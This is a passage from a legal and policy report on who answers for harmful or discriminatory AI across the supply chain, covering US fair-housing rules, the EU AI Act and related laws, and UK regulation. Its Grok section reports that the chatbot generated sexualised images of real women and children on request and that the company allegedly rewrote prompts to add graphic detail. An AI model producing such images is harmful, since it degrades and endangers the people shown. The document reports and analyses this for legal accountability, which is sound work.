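Both suits relied on disparate impact, which federal officials have been trying to remove from housing regulation. In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a rule recognising disparate impact claims and setting a three-step test. The tenant must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest. If it does, the tenant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

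The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), written for landlords, reports that HUD withdrew guidance it considered inconsistent with the Act. On 14 January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations. HUD appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

Deleting the regulations would not abolish the claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act allows them. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would have to decide, without guidance from the regulations, when a claim succeeds. The Second Circuit applied HUD's test in *CoreLogic* and noted that appeals courts in other regions have read the 2015 judgment as requiring stricter proof of causation. Such differences could grow without a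 common federal test.

Tenants have also lost the federal government's support. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* had asked the Second Circuit to set aside the ruling in CoreLogic's favour. By November 2026, HUD was instead investigating Wells Fargo's programmes to expand home ownership among households of colour, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026).

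### How far the states have filled the gap

State attorneys general have mostly defended the law so far. In September 2026, 14 of them issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office), which tells businesses and residents that disparate impact law remains enforceable and that federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes. *Attorney General Mayes Secures Full Victory in Lawsuit* (Arizona Attorney General's Office) reports that a coalition of 16 won a case against the federal government over fair housing protections. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

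Attorneys general can also sue. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student loan company, for $2.5 million over its use of AI to assess borrowers. Earnest was the lender, so the case did not test whether a state could reach a software supplier. Kelley's reading of Massachusetts's aiding-and-abetting law offers a way to do that, and a state suing under its own law does not face the obstacle that defeated the Connecticut Fair Housing Center.

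A tenant's protection depends on where she lives. A voucher holder in a state that does not prohibit discrimination based on source of income could not bring Louis's source-of-income claim. She would have to show that the score disadvantaged people of her race or another group that the federal Act protects. In Connecticut, New York and Vermont, the three states in the Second Circuit, any tenant who sues a vendor under the federal Act must also get past the first-step rule.

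## Grok: when the model provider also runs the service

NEC, Workday and SafeRent each supplied software to an organisation that then dealt with the person affected. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, reached the public without such an intermediary. According to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, xAI built it for general use, and X, the social network in the same corporate group, embedded a version in its platform. When people used it to undress women and children in photographs, regulators could go directly to the group that had made the model.

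### The images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter a photo of a real person by typing a few words. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The research organisation AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

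X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers. The prime minister's office complained that this merely turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. In mid-January xAI restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Reuters tested Grok again in early February and still obtained sexualised images, even after warning it that the people shown had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

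### What the authorities did

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, blocking Grok over the weekend of 10 January, as Euronews (2026) reported.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires services on which users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in mid-October, and Ofcom had not issued the provisional notice that must come before a final decision. It had set aside the part about children's access to pornography after X corrected a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports.

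Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to order internet companies to block a site. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's online safety director, acknowledged in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that this court process is not especially quick. He suggested that the committee consider a new power to make a service take interim action in urgent cases. X made its January changes under public pressure, without being ordered to.

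The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation on 3 February that, unlike Ofcom's, included xAI as well as X. According to Ofcom (2026), the ICO's investigation covers both the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies handled personal data lawfully and had adequate safeguards against harmful images. The ICO appears not to have announced an outcome by early December.

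The European Commission followed Britain on 26 January, using the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms identify and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle published her analysis. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, platforms that embed a general-purpose model will have to examine the risks it brings. But that duty would fall on X, which runs the platform, and not on xAI, which makes the model.

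French prosecutors used criminal law, and police searched X's Paris offices in early February. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI in mid-January and within days demanded that it stop producing the images. Like the ICO, Bonta was dealing with the company that made the model.

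### Who made the picture?

In the example of the 600 employers, each company in the chain can blame another for a rejection. With Grok, one corporate group trained the model, chose its safeguards, ran the account that published the images and owned the site where they appeared. A regulator that finds a safeguard missing therefore does not have to work out which company should have supplied it. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

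Apart from xAI, the only party to blame is the user. In July 2026 xAI sued an American man, alleging that he had misused Grok to create child abuse material. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, had sued xAI in the High Court in June over images of her in a bikini and a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". xAI's defence in that case also blames its users. Asato's claim relies on privacy and data protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, calls the case the first high-profile British test of a developer's direct liability for what its tool generates.

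The company, now part of Musk's SpaceX and renamed SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the images it left online as fictitious, so they could not breach Asato's privacy. On data protection, it says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". A model provider could make a similar argument about a vendor's prompts. Asato replies that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. If the court agrees, SpaceXSI did much of what a separate vendor would otherwise do, so a judgment for Asato on those facts would be of limited use against a provider whose model only responds to requests from a vendor's software.

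Asato also wants an order for permanent technical measures to stop Grok creating manipulated images of her. A court could supervise that more easily than an order to remove bias from a model, because anyone can check whether Grok still produces such images. As long as SpaceXSI runs the model on its own computers, it can apply the block to every user at once.

### The same image in a different app

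Ofcom's investigation concerns the company that runs X. In February 2026 Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which xAI provides. The Online Safety Act broadly covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

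If a man asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photo and the image appears on X, the platform has duties to deal with it. If he makes the image in a standalone app and saves it to his phone, the Act generally covers it only if it is pornographic, and then the company must check users' ages. In both cases the man could be breaking criminal law, because creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent has been an offence since 6 February 2026.

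Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told MPs and peers on 4 February that some chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within Ofcom's remit, and that it had no powers over the "upstream layer" where companies build models, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Ofcom (2026) gave technology companies a few weeks in September to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, but those measures concern the spread of images on platforms. If xAI were not in the same corporate group as a social network, Ofcom's main way of dealing with Grok would have been to act against another company's platform.

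Ofcom has less power over bias. Breeze told the Committee that discriminatory content counts as illegal only if it amounts to a crime, although platforms must also protect children from some lawful material. A chatbot that advised women to ask for lower salaries than equally experienced men would break neither rule.

Data protection law reaches further up the value chain. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the same hearing that the ICO's remit covers personal data from model training to finished apps. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, the ICO would gain the power to require technical reports from outside experts at the company's expense. Malcolm expected these reports to show how companies build models and test them for bias. For the woman with 41 rejections, this may be the most useful power any British regulator has over a model provider, since the EHRC can seek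 information from a provider but can't commission an audit at its expense.

The ICO has already dealt with providers as a group. In October, ten leading AI developers committed to improving their data protection practices (Burt, 2026, *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*). But data protection law covers only personal data, and some of its rights are hard to apply to a trained model. For example, Malcolm said that a company asked to delete someone's data cannot simply erase what a model has learned about them, so it may have to filter the model's answers instead. He accepted that there were open questions about regulating foundation models.

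### Why equality regulators did not lead

The Joint Committee on Human Rights listed sexualised deepfakes of women and girls among the human rights harms it heard about. Yet no equality body appears to have opened a case over the Grok images. Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, gave evidence alongside Breeze and Malcolm and mentioned Grok only as an example of a general-purpose model.

Part of the explanation is that an equality case is harder to prove. It requires comparing how a service affects women and men, or showing that the company's conduct related to sex. An indecent image of a child is illegal whoever it shows, so a regulator does not have to make that comparison. The EHRC also cannot impose fines, so it could put less pressure on X than Ofcom could.

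The regulators also differ in resources and in their ties to other regulators. Breeze said Ofcom employed about 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, while the EHRC's budget remained frozen. Ofcom and the ICO share an office, worked together on Grok, and belong to a forum of digital regulators with the competition and financial authorities. The EHRC is not a member, though it has worked with the forum on a project about fairness in AI.

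Ofcom is investigating whether X dealt properly with illegal images. Leaving the matter to Ofcom would therefore omit the equality law question of whether a feature that degrades women makes X a worse service for them than for men. That question also covers images that are humiliating but lawful.

### Is a public chatbot a service under the Equality Act?

Section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 applies to services offered to the public, "for payment or not", so it fits a chatbot that anyone can sign up for. The provider could not turn people away because of their race. Section 31 treats a lower-quality service as a form of refusal, so giving women worse career advice could also breach section 29.

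A woman who uses X could argue that the image tool was indirectly discriminatory. The company let anyone alter any user's photos, and women were more likely to be harmed by this practice. The AI Forensics figures allow a rough estimate of how much more likely. If the 19% who did not appear to be women were men, and men and women had posted equal numbers of photos on X, a woman's risk would be 81 divided by 19, or about 4.3 times a man's. If women had posted only 40% of the photos, it would be (81/40) ÷ (19/60), or about 6.4 times. The company would have to justify the practice, and it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that required sexual images of people who had not agreed to them.

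She could also claim harassment, since a service provider must not subject its users to unwanted conduct related to sex that violates their dignity. SpaceXSI would presumably argue, as it does against Asato, that the conduct was the other user's.

Only people who use the service, or want to, can bring either claim. If someone uploads a photo of a woman who has never had an X account, section 29 gives her no claim, although the damage may be the same. Privacy and data protection law do protect her, which helps explain why Asato's lawyers chose them.

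A provider would also rely on exceptions in the Act. Under Schedule 3, section 29 does not cover "content services", a term from communications law for supplying material to be sent over electronic networks. Parliament meant to protect broadcasters' and publishers' editorial freedom, but the term could also cover a chatbot's answers. A claimant would reply that advice written for one person is more like a consultation than a programme. The EU's directive on sex discrimination in goods and services has a similar exception for media content, so bringing the claim in another European country might not avoid the problem.

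Schedule 25 protects companies that merely store what their users supply. X could rely on it for a photo that a user uploaded, but much less easily for an image that Grok generated. Courts do not appear to have applied either exception to a chatbot, and the EHRC could support a case to find out whether they would. A claim that a chatbot gives worse answers to one sex would test the duty more clearly than the Grok images, because nobody could blame another user for the answers.

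### The EU ban on nudification tools

An EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Legislators added it to the AI Act's prohibitions, which apply to companies that put an AI system on the EU market and organisations that use one. The ban is meant to cover both apps built to make such images and general-purpose systems released without reasonable safeguards against them, so a company in xAI's position cannot defend itself by saying that its chatbot has many other purposes.

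The AI Act's ban does not bind a man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photo, because the Act does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. His conduct is left to national criminal law. The ban also applies to AI systems rather than to the models inside them. xAI has to comply as the provider of the Grok chatbot, but if a vendor built an image app on xAI's model under its own name, the vendor would normally be the system's provider. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another prohibition before it had enforced the rules that already applied to X.

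## The EU AI Act: duties written for each link in the chain

The ban on nudification tools is a small part of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. The Act sets separate duties for the company that makes a model, the company that builds a product on it and the organisation that uses the product. It works more like product safety law than anti-discrimination law, which usually begins with a person who suffered a disadvantage. Companies must test and document before anyone complains, and public authorities check whether they did. The Act applies to anyone who places a model or system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

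Under the Act, a recruitment product built on another company's language model has two "providers", the company that supplies the model and the vendor that supplies the system.

Many of the duties do not apply yet. The rules for model providers have applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as needing strict controls, were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 August 2028.

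### What a model provider must tell a vendor

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The information given to those companies must let them understand the model's limitations and meet their own duties under the Act.

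*Annex XII* of the Act sets the minimum information that a model provider must give companies that build on its model. It includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data, but not the results of any bias test. Annex XI, the longer list for regulators, requires the provider to describe any methods it used to detect identifiable biases in its data. The provider must therefore describe these methods to the authorities if they ask, but need not volunteer them to a company that sells hiring software.

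The vendor can ask the model's developer for more information. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign it promise to answer a vendor's request for necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, though they can withhold trade secrets. When the Code came out in mid-2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain this promise.

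A recruitment vendor could use such a request to find out which groups the provider compared, and on which tasks. But if the provider never tested the model on CVs, it has no results to send, and Article 53 does not oblige it to run the test. Providers that release their weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to give vendors even the basic documentation, unless the model is classed as having systemic risk.

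### Is discrimination a systemic risk?

Article 55 places heavier duties on providers of the most capable models. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the European Commission is reviewing. If discrimination counts as a systemic risk, these providers must look for it themselves.

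The Code largely leaves providers to decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that signatories must assess for every model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how signatories must also list other risks the model could pose. They must consider risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives non-discrimination as an example. The provider then decides whether the risk is systemic for its own model.

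Critics objected while experts were still drafting the Code. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, pointed out that recital 110 of the Act itself gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk. CDT attributed the omission to a narrow reading of the Act that counts only risks caused by a model's advanced capabilities. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the provider of any model in the systemic-risk group must assess every listed type of risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

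The Act gives the narrow reading some support by defining a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Small and old models discriminate too, so bias in general is hardly specific to the most capable ones. Rejection of the same person by every employer may be different, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often, even in their mistakes, and the definition also refers to harm that spreads at scale along the value chain. A provider that recorded discrimination as "not systemic" without testing whether the same people were rejected everywhere its model was used would have weak documentation. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that documentation inadequate under Article 55.

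The duty to report serious incidents is a less obvious way to reach general-purpose models. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as the equality directives. Under the Code, a provider must send a first report within 15 days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model led to the breach, even indirectly. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs.

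Suppose a court finds that one of the 600 employers discriminated against older applicants, and a lawyer sends the model provider the judgment and matched-CV tests suggesting that the model was the source. The provider would have to investigate and report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The applicant would not receive the report, and the other 599 employers would not be told about it automatically.

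### The vendor has to look for bias

The Act's main duty to test for discrimination falls on the provider of a high-risk system. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers all three products in the running example. Article 6 exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, such as software that scores applicants.

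The Act's high-risk list would have covered several of the products in the European disputes, including exam monitoring software, credit scores and Facebook's delivery of job adverts. Uber's face check would not count as high-risk biometric identification because it only confirmed that a courier was the account holder, but the list does include systems that decide whether to end someone's work. Tenant screening by private landlords is not a separate category, so a product like the SafeRent Score would qualify only if an authority treated it as a credit score.

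Article 10 requires the vendor to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. Since EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, a vendor would have to check features such as a long career break, not just change names. Its technical file must describe how it measured potentially discriminatory impacts, and its instructions to employers must, where appropriate, state how the system performs for particular groups.

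For recruitment systems, the vendor carries out this assessment without an outside inspector. The Act sets no figure for an acceptable gap, so a vendor that found the 3-point difference between men and women in the running example would have to decide whether it needed correcting and later defend that decision to an authority.

It is less clear who is responsible for the model's original training data. Article 10 covers the training, validation and testing data used to develop the system. A vendor that fine-tunes the model on its customers' past hiring decisions clearly must examine those decisions, including whether recruiters disliked career breaks. A vendor that only writes prompts can argue that the duty covers only its test data, because the Act limits the rules to testing data for systems developed without training a model. An authority could reply that the system is still built on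 a trained model. But the vendor cannot inspect that model's training data and so could not comply with the stricter reading. Authorities will therefore probably concentrate on the vendor's tests.

Those tests have to reflect how customers use the product. The Article 9 risk assessment covers foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and vendors can foresee that employers will add their own text. Karvonen and Marks found gaps that appeared only with such text, so a vendor would struggle to justify testing without it.

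### Testing for ethnic bias without ethnic data

Data protection law generally forbids companies from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. These exclude sex and age, so a vendor can compare men with women, or older applicants with younger ones, under the ordinary rules. It needs an exception to compare ethnic groups using real applicants' data.

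Article 4a, which the Omnibus added in place of an earlier rule, lets the vendor of a high-risk system use special categories of personal data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The vendor must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected.

The requirement to try other data first could be an obstacle for vendors, because they can test a language model with invented CVs that carry different names. But Keita and colleagues found that the wording of CVs, rather than the name, produced most of the salary gap between men and women. Tests with invented CVs detect only the effects of signals that the tester thought to include. A vendor could therefore argue that it also needs results from real applicants, whose schools, addresses and writing differ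 in ways a tester might not anticipate.

The ban on access by other parties limits how far the vendors can pool evidence. The three vendors could not give each other, or the model provider, a list of applicants with their ethnic origins. They could probably exchange totals, such as how many people in each group applied and how many reached a shortlist, if the groups were large enough to hide individuals. Totals would show a small gap across 600 employers, but not that the same woman had applied 50 times.

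The Omnibus extended the exception to model providers and deployers, but only as a permission. Under Article 4a, the extension creates no duty to detect bias. A model provider can therefore still choose not to test for ethnic bias, though it can no longer say that EU law prevents it from testing.

### When a user becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* moves the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

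One of the 600 employers might stop paying its vendor and instead have staff paste applications into a general chatbot and ask it to pick the best ten, even though the chatbot's terms forbid its use for hiring decisions. On the most natural reading of Article 25, the employer has then turned a general system into a recruitment system and become its provider. It must take on the vendor's duties, including testing for bias, writing the technical file and registering the system. A recruiter who does this once, without telling anyone, may make the employer responsible for all of this.

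Normally the original provider must help, which under the Omnibus includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use is probably enough. The employer then has the heaviest duties in the chain and no right to help from the company that knows the system best.

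There is a case for this rule, because a chatbot company cannot prepare a recruitment file for every customer, and an employer that ignores a clear prohibition has chosen to take the risk. The rule is harder to defend if the company knows that thousands of recruiters ignore the prohibition, or if its sales staff promote the product for hiring. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional material, so a company that advertised its chatbot to recruiters would find it hard to rely on its terms. Otherwise, the Act places no general duty on the company to enforce the prohibition.

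Fine-tuning raises a separate question, which is whether the vendor becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough test: whether the modification took more than a third of the calculations used to train the original. A hiring vendor will rarely come close. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads). Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, took 10²⁵ calculations to train, and learns from 100,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each:

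6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹.

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 55,000 times as much. The vendor remains responsible for its recruitment system but does not take on the model provider's duties.

### The contract between vendor and model provider

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the vendor of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. The original wording listed systems, tools, services, components and processes. The Omnibus added "AI model", so model providers can no longer argue that the requirement doesn't cover them. It also made a breach punishable by a fine.

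For the woman with 41 rejections, this may be the Act's most useful sentence about model providers. It does not require them to test for bias, but it gives a vendor a legal basis for demanding what it needs to meet its own testing duty, such as notice of model updates. Reed and colleagues described suppliers withholding what they know for commercial reasons, and the article works against that practice. However, the parties negotiate the terms themselves, so a small vendor may have to accept whatever a large provider offers. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

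The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this means a company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download must have a written agreement with every recruitment vendor that builds on them, though it may never learn that the vendor exists. Authorities might accept a standard document attached to the download, but the Act does not state that this is enough.

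### What the employer still has to do

The deployer's duties in Article 26 are lighter. An employer must follow the vendor's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also make sure the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer that has reason to think the system poses a risk, including to fundamental rights, must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authority.

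The deployer must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Ellen Lefley told the British inquiry that people cannot complain about software they do not know exists, and this duty addresses that obstacle. The notice does not have to name the underlying model.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and what they will do if it happens. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The 40 councils among the 600 employers would have to do this assessment, but most of the private employers would not.

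The table applies these rules to the running example.

| Party | Must it test for bias? | On what data? | Since or from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | No, but it must document any methods for detecting bias in its training data | – | August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Only if discrimination counts as a systemic risk of that model | Its own evaluations | August 2025 |
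| Vendor that prompts the model | Yes | Test data that represents likely applicants | December 2027 |
| Vendor that fine-tunes the model | Yes | The same, plus the past hiring decisions it trains on | December 2027 |
| Private employer using a vendor's product | No, but it must monitor the system | Its own logs and the input data it controls | December 2027 |
| Council using a vendor's product | No, but it must also assess effects on fundamental rights | Its own plans and the vendor's instructions | December 2027 |
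| Employer using a chatbot against its terms | Yes, as the new provider | Its own test data, without help from the chatbot's maker | December 2027 |

### Products that escape the new deadline

The dates in the table apply to new products. A high-risk system already on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus's explanatory recitals, a vendor that sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same version to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If all 600 employers buy a product before December 2027, its use by the private companies among them could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for years.

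A vendor would probably lose the exemption if the provider behind a paid interface replaced its model and the product then scored applicants differently, since that looks like a significant change of design. A vendor that continues to run the same downloaded weights keeps the exemption. The Act thus gives some vendors a reason to stay with an old model, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues the old model was the one that favoured white over Black names.

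### Who can investigate

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. For high-risk systems, they can demand the documentation and data sets, order corrections and take a product off the market. An order against a vendor could therefore change its product for every customer.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose provider also made the model or belongs to the same corporate group. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, including Grok on X and Facebook's job adverts. It can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties. In the running example, national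 authorities would supervise the three vendors, but the AI Office would supervise the model provider's own hiring product if it sold one.

The Commission alone enforces the rules on models. Its powers to demand information, test a model or have it withdrawn began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A vendor can complain to the AI Office that its model provider broke the rules. Vendors are best placed to notice missing information, but they must be willing to report a supplier they depend on.

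### What changed for equality bodies

Article 77 gives equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights access to the records companies keep under the Act. *Article 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new versions side by side. Originally, a body could request documents about high-risk uses directly, as long as it informed the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, it must ask the market surveillance authority, which must, if necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

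The change adds an intermediary, which could slow an investigation or filter what reaches the equality body. But the new version covers "any information or documentation" instead of documents alone, and no longer mentions only high-risk uses. It also requires the two authorities to help each other and preserves any power an equality body has under other laws to question a company directly, such as the access to information that the 2024 equality body directives require. A small body without engineers may be better off working through an authority that can compel a vendor to cooperate, provided the authority treats the request as urgent.

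The more valuable part of Article 77, which did not change, lets an equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred. The authority could then run matched CVs through all three recruitment products, which neither the applicant nor any one employer could do.

To get information about the model itself, an equality body would first go to the national market surveillance authority. If that authority cannot complete its investigation without the information, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If the Office lacks the information, the request goes to the model provider. Confidentiality rules apply throughout, so the equality body could not freely give the provider's documents to a claimant.

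Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, an Austrian government website, explains that an equality body qualifies only if it has supervisory or enforcement powers under national law. Some equality bodies mainly give advice and non-binding opinions, so their governments could leave them off the list. Until December 2027, the bodies that qualify will also have little to request about most recruitment products, because vendors do not yet have to create the records.

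### Complaints, explanations and fines

The rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not guarantee her a decision. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right also covers cases in which a recruiter made the final choice. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 86, so an employer would have some justification for refusing a request before December 2027. The employer owes the explanation, but may have to ask its vendor for it.

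Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* sets out a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches by vendors and deployers. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies, so a vendor with a turnover of €4 million would face at most €120,000. Model providers face the same maximum, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The list of breaches that carry these fines omits the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27, so any penalty for a council that skips it depends on national law.

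### No compensation for the applicant

Fines go to public budgets, and the Act gives victims no right to damages. To address this, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output.

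The proposal would have covered discrimination, because it applied to any harm for which national law allowed a fault-based claim. It would have helped claimants most against vendors, who have a specific duty to look for bias. A model provider could still have argued that its duty to inform vendors is not meant to protect job applicants. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

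The European Union still has its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date a day earlier, so the directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

The directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. In one respect it reaches further up the chain than equality law, because it also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable. A claimant could argue that a language model inside a product is such a component. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. A model provider could therefore rely less on its terms of use than it can under Article 25 of the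 AI Act.

But the directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Recital 24 says that discrimination, privacy violations and pure economic loss "should not by themselves trigger liability". A woman who lost 41 chances of a job because a model marked her down for a career break could not claim her lost earnings for the discrimination alone.

The words "by themselves" allow a narrow claim, because personal injury includes medically certified damage to psychological health. If a doctor certified that the rejections had caused a depressive illness, she could claim for the illness and for the income lost because of it. She would still have to show that the product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and that this defect, rather than the ordinary strain of looking for work, had made her ill. The directive does not affect other compensation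 laws. For the discrimination itself, she would have to rely on national equality law, usually against the employer, or on the GDPR if someone had mishandled her data.

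## Colorado: a duty on developers to prevent discrimination, and what became of it

The EU's AI Act requires the vendor to look for bias but requires much less of the company that developed the model. In May 2024 Colorado adopted a law that would have required both developers of AI systems and the organisations using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with one that drops this duty.

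### Reasonable care

The 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered decisions that significantly affected people's access to employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It classed an AI system as high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in one. The developer of a high-risk system had to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination.

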